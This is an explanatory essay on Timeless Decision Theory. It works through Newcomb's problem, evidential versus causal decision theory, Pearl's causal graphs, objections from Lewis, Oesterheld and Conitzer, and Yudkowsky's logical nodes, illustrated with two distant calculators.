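# Timeless Decision Theory: Choice as the Output of a Shared Computation

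## Newcomb's problem, expected utility and causal graphs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Timeless Decision Theory (TDT) is a decision theory aimed mainly at cases in which someone can predict what the agent will do, or in which two agents think so much alike that each one's choice is a guide to the other's. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, built it largely from two standard parts, the rule of maximising expected utility and the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He changed what an agent supposes when it compares its options. In causal decision theory, the agent supposes a different physical act, while in TDT it supposes a different output of the abstract computation that produces the act, wherever that computation runs. The motivation for this change is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

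### The two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the player chooses, the predictor forecasts the choice, and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecasts that the player will take that box alone. The predictor then leaves, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the box's contents. The player knows all this, and also knows that the predictor has played the game many times without a mistake. The game has four possible payoffs.

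| | Forecast: opaque box alone | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whichever forecast the predictor made. But past players who took only the opaque box got $1,000,000, while those who took both got $1,000.

Tossing a coin doesn't help the player in the version that the philosopher Robert Nozick gave in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), because the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. The predictor's record must include players who took only the opaque box and players who took both boxes. Yudkowsky points out that if every past player had taken only the opaque box, the predictor could have a perfect record just by filling the box every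 time.

Both answers have substantial support. Nozick sorted the first 148 letters that readers of *Scientific American* sent in about the puzzle. Of these, 89 favoured taking the opaque box alone, 37 favoured taking both, five proposed some form of cheating, and 17 rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers (2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*), 39% of the 1,071 respondents to this question accepted or leaned toward both boxes, 31% toward one, and 31% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 73% favoured both boxes and 21% favoured one, according to a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. TDT favours the opaque box alone, which is the minority view among these specialists. They may understand the problem better, or their training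 may have led them to abandon a sound first reaction, as Yudkowsky thinks, and counting opinions cannot settle which.

### Expected utility and the two standard rules

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that assigns utility 5 to vanilla ice cream, 10 to chocolate and 0 to getting neither. This agent would trade a 10% chance of chocolate (0.1 × 10 = 1) for a 30% chance of vanilla (0.3 × 5 = 1.5). It would also trade a 90% chance of vanilla (4.5) for a 50% chance of chocolate (5). The agent need not be selfish or care only about pleasure, and its utilities can depend on the welfare of strangers as long as its preferences are consistent.

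In most decisions, the probability of each outcome depends on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. An expected-utility formula therefore has to use the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act, and the two standard theories disagree about how to interpret that "if".

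Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as a piece of evidence. Write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and *u(o)* for its utility. The expected utility of *a* is then

EU(a) = Σ u(o) · p(o | a),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and p(o | a) is the probability of *o* once the agent takes it as an observed fact that *a* occurs. Updating on an observed fact in this way is conditioning. Causal decision theory (CDT) has a formula of the same shape with a different weight:

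EU(a) = Σ u(o) · p(o | do(a)).

Here p(o | do(a)) is the probability of *o* if something were to set the act to *a* from outside, whatever would otherwise have led up to it. Such a setting is an intervention. (Yudkowsky writes it with a hat over the *a*, which means the same.)

The two weights often agree, but they differ when an event is evidence of something it does not cause. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the difference between auspicious acts, which are good news, and efficacious acts, which do some good.

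Newcomb's problem drives the two apart by a wide margin. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about players of either kind, and let utility be proportional to dollars. For EDT, taking the opaque box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The predictor need not even be good. If it is right with probability *r*, the two acts come out level when

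1,000,000r = 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r),

which gives *r* = 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents found that threshold for themselves and saw no further problem. A follower of CDT takes both boxes at any level of accuracy, because nothing the player does now affects a forecast already made.

Other formulations of CDT do not use *do*. Some philosophers weight outcomes by the probability of statements such as "if the agent were to do *a*, then *o* would follow". David Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses about how things depend causally on the agent's acts. These versions make the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, but the version with *do* is more useful for what follows because it can be computed mechanically.

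### Causal graphs

Computing p(o | do(a)) requires knowing which variables depend on which, as well as their probabilities. A causal graph records these dependencies as arrows from cause to effect, with no path of arrows leading back to its starting point. In Yudkowsky's example, borrowed from Pearl, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect how wet the sidewalk is, which affects how slippery it is. Yudkowsky gives sample probabilities for one possible state of affairs.

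| Variable | Direct causes in the graph | Value | Probability, given the values of the direct causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | none | summer | 25% |
| Rain | season | no rain | 80% |
| Sprinkler | season | on | 30% |
| Wetness | rain, sprinkler | damp | 99% |
| Slipperiness | wetness | treacherous | 80% |

To find the probability of the whole state of affairs, multiply down the last column: 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 4.8%. In general the joint probability factorises into one term for each variable, conditional only on that variable's direct causes:

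p(season, rain, sprinkler, wetness, slipperiness) = p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(wetness | rain, sprinkler) · p(slipperiness | wetness).

Observation could refute this claim. Probability theory alone lets us write any joint probability as a product in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones. The graph removes many of those dependences. It implies, for instance, that someone who knows whether it is raining and whether the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about wetness from the season. If each of the five variables had only two values, an unrestricted distribution would need 31 separate numbers, while this graph would need 11.

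That last example is a case of screening off, in which two correlated variables become independent once we fix the value of a third. Rain and sprinkler use are probably correlated over the year, since people water their lawns in dry months, yet neither affects the other. According to the graph, the correlation disappears once we fix the season. Wetness likewise screens off slipperiness from rain, since a wet sidewalk is equally slippery whether the water came from rain or a sprinkler. Fixing a common effect can instead make independent variables correlated. Within one season, rain and sprinkler use are independent, but if the sidewalk is wet and it is not raining, the sprinkler is probably on.

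The same example shows the difference between seeing and doing. In summer, on the figures above, the chance of rain is 20% and the chance that the sprinkler is on is 30%. Suppose for simplicity that the sidewalk is wet exactly when it is raining or the sprinkler is on. The chance of a wet sidewalk is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. Someone who sees that the sidewalk is wet should raise the probability of rain from 20% to 0.20/0.44, or about 45%. Someone who empties a bucket of water over it should leave the probability of rain at 20%.

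For the observer, every arrow stays in place and inference runs along the arrows in both directions, from cause to effect and back. For the person with the bucket, one deletes the arrows into wetness, because the weather no longer settles whether the sidewalk is wet. In the formula this means striking out one factor, p(wetness | rain, sprinkler), and putting the chosen value of wetness into what remains:

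p(season, rain, sprinkler, slipperiness | do(wet)) = p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(slipperiness | wet).

Pouring a bucket of water on the sidewalk doesn't change the probabilities of season, rain or sprinkler. It changes only the probability of slipperiness, which is downstream of the wet sidewalk. EDT has an agent treat its own act like an observation that the sidewalk is wet, which is evidence about the causes upstream, while CDT has the agent treat it like pouring the bucket, which affects only what is downstream.

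Interventions also give causal claims a testable meaning. Rain and wet sidewalks are correlated, which could be because rain wets sidewalks, because wet sidewalks cause rain, or because some hidden third factor causes both (Yudkowsky's example is pink rabbits living inside a hollow Earth). If we pour water on the sidewalk, no rain follows, which rules out the second hypothesis. If we seed the clouds to make it rain, the sidewalk gets wet, which rules out the third.

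### The Markov condition

One can also write a causal graph as a set of computations. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own random term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. Wetness, for example, is a function of rain, the sprinkler and a random term that covers other causes, such as dew. An intervention on a variable replaces its function with a constant. All the uncertainty is in the random terms, and the method works only if they are independent of one another. This requirement, called the Markov condition, means that the graph must account for every correlation among its variables.

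Yudkowsky shows how the condition can fail. He rolls a die, seals the result in two envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. At each place a confederate rolls another die and adds it to the number in the envelope. A graph might include only the two local dice and the two sums, and treat the envelopes as random background. It would have no arrow between its two halves, so it would wrongly imply that the sums are independent. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, both envelopes must hold at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5.

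Making the number in the envelopes a separate variable, with an arrow to each sum, repairs the graph. Given that number, the sums are independent, so the Markov condition holds again. Neither place influences the other in the repaired graph. Someone who learns the Mongolian sum updates their beliefs about Neptune without changing anything there.

People already judge explanations this way. If two coins in distant places matched for a thousand flips, nobody would be satisfied with calling it "an unexplained correlation". Either one coin affects the other or something affects both, and a causal graph that shows neither is incomplete.

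### From Nozick's paper to the 2010 report

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the two-box problem, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but said he expected a satisfactory solution to go much deeper than he had gone. Robert Stalnaker suggested a causal way of computing expected utility in a letter to Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978 and distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky took the graphs from Pearl's book *Causality*, published in 2000.

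TDT first appeared in public as a set of ideas on an internet forum. In 2009 Wei Dai, who was working on a related theory, asked Yudkowsky why he had not mentioned earlier that his theory mainly concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, such as the answer to an unfinished multiplication. Yudkowsky replied that August with a post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which lists the starting ideas for readers who already know the debates over Newcomb's problem and Pearl's work on causation. He wrote there that a proper explanation would probably take a small book. The 2010 report is roughly that book, at well over a hundred pages, and was published by the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

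The post also states the theory in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Yudkowsky adds that this includes the output of every other instance and simulation of the same computation. An instance is any physical process that carries out the computation. The LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory* suggests picturing the predictor in Newcomb's problem as running an instance to make its forecast.

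## How causal decision theory treats a forecast already made

For causal decision theory, it matters what the forecast depends on, but not how the predictor works. Yudkowsky sets out this dependence in the causal graph behind the standard analysis. At 7 a.m. the predictor studies the player's state of mind. By 7:30 it has made its forecast and either filled the opaque box or left it empty. At 8 a.m. the player chooses. In the graph, arrows run from the state of mind to both the forecast and the act, and from the forecast to the contents of the box. The act and the contents together determine the payoff, but no arrow connects them to each other.

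In this graph, the predictor's record is accurate because acts and contents both depend on the state of mind at 7 a.m., much as rain and sprinkler use are correlated because both depend on the season.

### Cutting the arrow into the act

Suppose that half of all players have a state of mind that leads them to take the opaque box alone, that the other half have one that leads them to take both, and that the forecast is right 99% of the time about each kind. The joint probability is

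p(state, forecast, contents, act) = p(state) · p(forecast | state) · p(contents | forecast) · p(act | state).

A player who conditions on taking the opaque box alone infers the first state of mind, and from that a 99% chance that the box is full. To intervene on the act instead, one deletes the arrow into it, which strikes out the last factor:

p(state, forecast, contents | do(act)) = p(state) · p(forecast | state) · p(contents | forecast).

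The act no longer appears on the right-hand side because *do* removes the link between the act and the player's state of mind, without changing the box. The probability that the box is full is therefore 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, whichever act the player supposes.

Players who know their own state of mind will start from a different probability that the opaque box is full. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) knows what kind of agent he is and that the predictor knew it too, so he is practically certain that the opaque box is empty. He remains practically certain even when he supposes that he takes only that box.

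Let *q* be the agent's probability that the box is full. Then

EU(opaque box alone) = 1,000,000q

EU(both boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so the agent doesn't need to work out *q*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) performs the same operation on a graph of the problem and sums up CDT as "Choose the action with the best causal effect".

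The argument, usually called dominance, is older than the graphs. If an agent prefers one act to another both when some condition holds and when it fails, and the choice cannot causally affect the condition, then the agent should prefer that act outright. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so that a friend on the far side can see inside. Whatever she sees, if she wants the player to have more money, she will hope that the player takes both boxes. The requirement about causal influence is essential, because without it the same argument would justify a student in not studying on the grounds that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails.

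Yudkowsky objects that the cut makes the agent treat itself as a special case. He imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched the predictor get a thousand games right. When Bob sees the next player take only the opaque box, he infers that it is full. But on his own turn, he evaluates his options on a graph in which his act has no causes, which differs from the graph that fitted the thousand games. A causal theorist can answer that Bob still believes the uncut graph describes the game and would use it to predict himself. He cuts the arrow only to work out what his act would bring about. I think this answer is coherent, but it requires Bob to keep the prediction of his act separate from his evaluation of it, and he does worse on the side bet described below if he can't.

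### The same verdict without graphs

Gibbard and Harper reached this verdict in 1978 by weighting outcomes with the probabilities of conditionals. On their reading, "If I took only the opaque box, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when the money is already there, so its probability is *q*. "If I took both, I would get $1,001,000" is true in the same circumstances, so its probability is also *q*. The sums are the same as before. In Lewis's version, the only hypotheses that matter here are that the box is full and that it is empty. The act does not affect which one is true, so the agent weights them by *q* and 1 − *q* under either act.

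These versions depend on how one reads a conditional, and Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, argues that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which conditional matters. One-boxers are convinced by an indicative conditional, that if I take one box I will be a millionaire, while two-boxers are convinced by a counterfactual one, that leaving the transparent box behind would cost me $1,000. One could also reason backwards from the choice to the prediction, so that if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the money would be there. Lewis calls such conditionals back-tracking and gives them no role in choice.

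The philosopher James Joyce defended the same verdict in 1999, partly by analogy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which presents TDT's successor, summarises the analogy with an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refraining from smoking to avoid the cancer is a mistake, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion. On Joyce's view, taking one box is the same kind of mistake, because it doesn't put money in the box. Gibbard and Harper also said that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a case of theirs in which a hidden trait causes both an act and a misfortune.

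Yudkowsky replies by offering a causal agent two binding commitments. One takes effect before the forecast and binds the agent to take only the opaque box. The other takes effect before the cancer develops and binds the agent not to smoke. The agent eagerly accepts the first, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but has no use for the second. The two problems therefore differ even by causal standards, but the difference arises while the agent can still influence the forecast. By 8 a.m. it no longer can, and a causal theorist can say that the analogy with the lesion is exact from then on.

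A causal agent who missed the chance to commit therefore takes both boxes and regrets being the kind of agent that does. In Yudkowsky's higher-stakes version, the transparent box holds ten dollars and the opaque box may hold a device that would save the Earth. The causal agent still takes both, and agrees that humanity would have been better off if he had adopted a different rule beforehand.

### If two-boxers are rational, why aren't they rich?

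Both sides agree that people who take one box usually end up with more money. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, stating the causal position, says that taking both boxes is the rational choice and that almost everyone who irrationally takes one ends up with a million dollars.

Lewis answers the taunt in his title by saying that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". According to him, there was no million to be had when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. If 1,000 players of each kind face a predictor that is right 99% of the time, 990 one-boxers and ten two-boxers find a full box, while ten one-boxers and 990 two-boxers find an empty one. With a full box, a two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000 and a one-boxer with $1,000,000. With an empty box, a two-boxer leaves with $1,000 and a one-boxer with nothing. Two-boxers do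 better in each group but far worse overall, because nearly all of them have empty boxes. According to Lewis, they had no say at 8 a.m. in which group they belonged to.

Gibbard and Harper concluded that, in general, a good enough predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis tried to show that both sides must accept this, whatever they think rationality is, but found that he couldn't. Suppose the predictor instead promises to leave the million only for a player it expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. Let M be the proposition that the million is there. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000 · p(M | one), and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000 · p(M | both) + 1,000. There are three possibilities.

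- If p(M | one) is less than p(M | both) + 0.001, then taking one box is the irrational choice. The predictor therefore rewards it, and p(M | one) is close to 1 while p(M | both) is close to 0. That contradicts the starting assumption.
- If p(M | one) is greater than p(M | both) + 0.001, then taking both is irrational. The predictor rewards that, the probabilities are reversed, and the assumption fails again.
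- If the two sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Both probabilities are then close to 0, and they cannot differ by 0.001 as the assumption requires.

Nobody can set up a game that foreseeably rewards acts evidential decision theory calls irrational, because announcing a large enough reward for an act makes it rational by that theory's standards. An evidential theorist can therefore consistently regard foreseeable wealth as a sign of rationality, and a causal theorist can consistently deny that it is. Lewis, a two-boxer, regretfully calls the dispute "a standoff".

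Yudkowsky and Soares think the causal side has the weaker case. They grant that one can build a problem to reward any bad rule, such as one where a predictor enriches only those who always choose the alphabetically first act. But they argue that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the act it expects, not to how a player reaches a decision, so any player who predictably takes one box gets the million. They add that calling one-boxing irrational in order to explain away its success assumes the point in dispute. That second argument seems right to me, but it favors neither side. The first is less effective, because Lewis's objection was that the act comes too late to make a difference, which is true whether the predictor responds to people's methods or only to their acts.

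Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to improve on the causal answer with a dialogue in which a two-boxer, debating a one-boxer, arrives at a new causal theory. On that theory, the mark of a rational agent is the wealth it creates in the long run, which may differ from the wealth it ends up with. A one-boxer has little reason to accept this measure, since measuring the wealth an act created already requires a view of what would have happened otherwise. Another paper, *Richness and rationality*, defends Lewis's position that the argument about riches does not settle the matter.

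### Paying not to know

Causal theorists can dismiss the millions as a reward for irrationality. Yudkowsky therefore looks for a case where a causal agent's behavior seems bad for a different reason. In his variant of the game, the predictor fills the box according to its forecast in 90% of rounds, as usual. In the other 10%, it waits until the player has chosen and fills the box only if the player took it alone. The player knows these odds but not which kind of round they are playing.

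A causal agent now takes only the opaque box. Let *q* be the probability that the box is full in a round where the predictor has already moved. Then

EU(opaque box alone) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000,000q = 100,000 + 900,000q

EU(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × (1,000,000q + 1,000) = 1,000 + 900,000q.

One box wins by $99,000 for every *q*. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets $1,000,000 in every round.

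Suppose that, before the predictor would make any forecast, a friend offers to tell the agent truthfully which kind of round it will be. The agent has a 90% chance of hearing that the predictor moves first. In that case he will take both boxes, and because the predictor will foresee this, he will get only $1,000. His expected payoff falls to 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $100,900. He should refuse the offer, and should pay up to $899,100 to stop the friend from talking. Yudkowsky regards a willingness to pay for ignorance as a terrible sign in a decision theory.

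The causal theorist has a good reply, which depends on when the friend speaks. The offer comes before the forecast, so hearing the answer changes the player whom the predictor is about to study. If the friend instead spoke up unexpectedly after any forecast had been made, hearing the answer could not affect that forecast.

| What the agent learns | Predictor moves first (90%) | Predictor moves second (10%) | Average |
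|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | takes one box, $1,000,000 | takes one box, $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The timing, before the forecast | takes both, $1,000 | takes one box, $1,000,000 | $100,900 |
| The timing, unexpectedly, after the forecast | takes both, $1,001,000 | takes one box, $1,000,000 | $1,000,900 |

In the last row the information is worth $900 to the causal agent, so he doesn't avoid facts in general. He avoids learning a fact when learning it would cause someone else to treat him worse. This happens in ordinary cases too, as when a witness is safer not knowing a name.

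That reply explains the refusal, but I don't think it removes the difficulty. The witness is in danger from other people, whereas the causal agent is protecting himself from the choice he would make once he knew. He is using ignorance in place of the binding commitment he would have liked to make. An agent who takes one box in both kinds of round gets $1,000,000 whether or not the friend speaks, so he has no reason to pay for silence.

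### A side bet on the opaque box

Yudkowsky's other case concerns the value of *q*. Dominance makes *q* irrelevant to the choice between one box and two, but it matters once the agent can also bet on whether the opaque box is full. Suppose the predictor has filled that box in 63 of the last 100 games. The agent regards his own act as independent of the forecast, so he adopts 63% as his probability that the box is full. He can press one of three buttons: the first takes only the opaque box, the second takes both boxes, and the third takes both and also bets $100, at 5-for-1, that the opaque box is full.

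If that means a return of $500 on the $100 stake, the bet is worth 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215 to him, so he presses the third button. But the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes, so one of them is empty. He leaves with $900, while a two-boxer who declined the bet would leave with $1,000. He makes a single, irrevocable choice among the three buttons, so he cannot choose his boxes, revise his probability and then turn down the bet.

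A causal theorist will say that this agent has ignored evidence. He knows that he follows CDT, that CDT recommends both boxes at any *q*, and that the predictor is reliable, so his probability that the box is full should be close to 0, far below the 20% at which the bet breaks even. CDT allows this reasoning, and Yudkowsky accepts that an agent who knows his own decision in advance is right to expect $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) that a causal agent may realise that the box will be empty, in which case he won't pay more than $1,000 to play. The side bet therefore exploits only causal agents who fail to apply what they know about themselves.

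Yudkowsky considers an agent who expects the box to be empty and so predicts that taking it alone would yield nothing. If the agent decides to try this once out of curiosity, and the predictor foresees it, the box will be full. Before trying, he therefore has to revise his prediction to $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two. His estimate of what an act would yield changes when he decides to perform it. Yudkowsky compares him to a physicist who replaces his theory's predictions with a rival theory's just before an unusual experiment.

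Yudkowsky himself sets out the causal reply that this is the wrong experiment. A test of what taking one box would do requires some outside force that the predictor didn't anticipate to press the button. The box would then be empty, as the agent predicted. The term *do* stands for this kind of outside push. But the agent at 8 a.m. is going to decide in the way the predictor expects, without an outside force moving his finger. The two sides agree about what would happen in each experiment but disagree about which one a deliberating agent should have in mind.

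### Two boxes for a dollar each

An agent can escape the side bet just by knowing its own theory, because CDT recommends the same act at every *q*. Oesterheld and Conitzer built a case in which the recommended act does vary. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

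Whichever box he buys has a 0.25 probability of containing $3, so he pays $1 for an expected $0.75 and loses $0.25 on average, whereas he would lose nothing by not buying. But a causal agent does not treat his choice as evidence about what the boxes contain. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. He calculates an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box and buys it, although once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

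Self-knowledge doesn't help him here. If he becomes confident that he will buy the first box, he should conclude that the money is probably in the second, which gives him a reason to switch. Once he expects to buy the second, the same reasoning gives him a reason to switch back. He also can't easily use Lewis's answer that the riches were reserved for others, because he could have kept his dollar, whereas a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never had access to the million.

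The second version adds an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He has then lost $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. In the game with the talkative friend, a causal agent could say that his payment protected the contents of the box. Here the seller fixed the contents on Sunday, so the payment only protects the buyer from his own purchase. An agent who followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, so the fault lies in Tuesday's choice.

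Causal theorists can reply that no seller could predict them well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that she needs very little accuracy. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the box she expects the buyer to leave, and he will still buy at a loss. Only a completely unpredictable buyer is safe, and they note that people are not very good at being unpredictable even when it would help them. They cite an online program for rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

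The buyer might toss a coin instead. If the seller cannot predict the toss, the buyer picks the box with the money at least half the time and makes a profit. But under standard CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than choosing a box directly, and it is permitted only when the two boxes look equally good. A seller who sees the buyer take out a coin could also empty both boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so the causal agent would go back to choosing directly. Some causal theorists amend the theory to require randomising in cases like this, which they can do without giving up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

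Causal decision theorists can also accept the losses, or say that the case is too artificial to be evidence about how to choose. Many people say the same of Newcomb's problem, where being wrong hardly matters if nobody ever meets the predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this defence is weaker against their case, because anyone able to predict a causal agent would have a financial motive to set it up.

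## Putting the output of a computation into a causal graph

The standard analysis of Newcomb's problem uses a causal graph in which every variable describes something physical, such as a state of mind or the contents of a box. TDT adds variables for the outputs of computations. Yudkowsky first argues for these variables with an example that involves only arithmetic, and later uses one to represent the agent's own decision.

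### Two calculators

*Timeless Decision Theory* describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are programmed to calculate 678 × 987 and display the answer at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, and they are too far apart for light to travel between them in time. Before then, an observer checks both machines transistor by transistor and concludes that each will multiply correctly, but she does not work out the answer herself. A reliable source then tells her that it is either 669,186 or 669,168.

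She has no reason to favour either number, so she gives each screen a 50% chance of showing 669,186. She knows that the machines are doing the same multiplication, so she gives a 50% chance to both showing 669,186, 50% to both showing 669,168, and 0% to the screens showing different numbers. If she regarded the screens as independent, she would instead give each of the four combinations a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance.

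Frequentists would reject these percentages because they define probability as the long-run frequency of a result in a repeatable process, and the product is a fixed number that either is 669,186 or is not. Yudkowsky replies that a die already rolled and sealed in an envelope also has a fixed result. He also borrows the physicist E. T. Jaynes's example of a churning barrel with 30 red balls and 10 white ones. The collisions inside may fully determine which ball comes out next, but someone who can't track them is still right to put the chance of red at 75%. Both that figure and the observer's 50% measure a person's ignorance.

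His other reply applies to anyone who has to make a choice. Suppose a frequentist must pick between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. The coin gamble would kill him with probability 15/16, about 94%. If he prefers to gamble on the product, he is treating 669,186 as less than 94% likely, and enough choices of this kind would narrow his figure to about 50%. A frequentist can still deny that this figure is a probability, but he needs such a number to calculate expected utility.

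### What it costs to treat the screens as independent

Yudkowsky then considers four bets on the screens.

| The ticket pays | If | Price | Value if the screens were independent | Value if both show the same product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Mongolia shows 669,186 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 | Neptune shows 669,168 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 | Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 | 10 cents | $25 | $0 |
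| $2.10 | Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168 | $2 | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

The first two tickets are bargains on either view. The third can never win, because it requires the screens to differ, yet someone who treated the screens as independent would pay up to $25 for it. The fourth always wins, because if the product is 669,186, the screen in Mongolia shows it, and if it is 669,168, the screen on Neptune does. The same person would turn this ticket down at $2 and miss a certain profit of ten cents.

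These mistakes do not depend on the figure of 50%. Let *r* be the observer's probability that the product is 669,186. If she treats the screens as independent, she values the third ticket at $100 × *r*(1 − *r*), which is more than zero unless she is certain of the answer. At *r* = 0.9 she would pay up to $9 for it.

### Why no physical common cause repairs the graph

A graph that makes the two calculators' screens independent must be missing a variable, as the first graph of the two envelopes was. The obvious candidate is the factory that built both calculators. Yudkowsky includes it, with an arrow to each calculator, because it explains why they are alike.

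The factory cannot explain the correlation that remains after the inspection. According to the Markov condition, as Spirtes states it in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, if a set of variables has no hidden common causes, each variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, once we fix its immediate causes. The immediate physical cause of what Mongolia's screen shows is the state of the calculator there, which the observer knows completely. Neptune's screen is not an effect of Mongolia's. If the graph contains only physical variables, the two screens must then be independent, which gives the 25% again. Earlier physical causes don't change this, because they affect the screens only through the calculators she has already examined.

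Unlike dice, the calculators stay informative about each other even after a complete inspection. If someone opened the envelope in Mongolia and examined everything physical that would affect the dice roll there, they might still be unable to predict it, but nothing they later heard from Neptune would help.

The observer has all the physical facts that settle what the screens will show, but she hasn't worked out what those facts imply, so her uncertainty is logical. She would be just as uncertain if she thought of the machines only as circuits. She would know that two identical circuits that start in the same state will end in the same state, but not which state that is. A logically omniscient agent, who knew every consequence of its own beliefs, would know the answer as soon as it finished the inspection, so only agents with limited time to compute need anything more in the graph.

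### The logical node

Yudkowsky adds a variable for the output of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. A variable of this kind, which stands for the unknown output of a known computation, is a logical node. Write *O* for the node, and *M* and *N* for what the Mongolian and Neptunian screens show. Once the observer has inspected the calculators, the joint probability is

p(O, M, N) = p(O) · p(M | O) · p(N | O).

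If both machines work perfectly, the probability that both show 669,186 is 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 50%. The probability that the machine in Mongolia shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168 is 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0. These are the probabilities the observer wanted, and the Markov condition holds again.

An observer can learn the node's value only indirectly, from something the node has an arrow to, such as one of the screens, a pocket calculator or her own work with pencil and paper.

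The node also gives sensible results when the machines make errors. Suppose each machine independently shows the right answer 99% of the time and the wrong candidate otherwise. The screens then agree with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%. Once the observer knows the product, learning whether Mongolia's screen is right doesn't change her probability that Neptune's is right.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives a similar example in which three slightly unreliable calculators compute 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. If they too are right 99% of the time, and the two numbers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of 56,088 are 0.99² × 0.01 to 0.01² × 0.99, or 99 to 1. The three results are evidence about the node, whose arrows lead to the screens, and therefore about the output of any other machine that computes the same product.

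A logical node can stand for a computation but not for an algorithm. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm, a template whose output depends on its input. Setting X to 987 and the input to 678 gives a computation, which has exactly one output. If a graph had a single node for the output of "multiplication", two calculators working on different products would have to show the same number. TDT assumes that the same computation has the same output wherever it runs, and Yudkowsky notes that nobody has yet found an exception.

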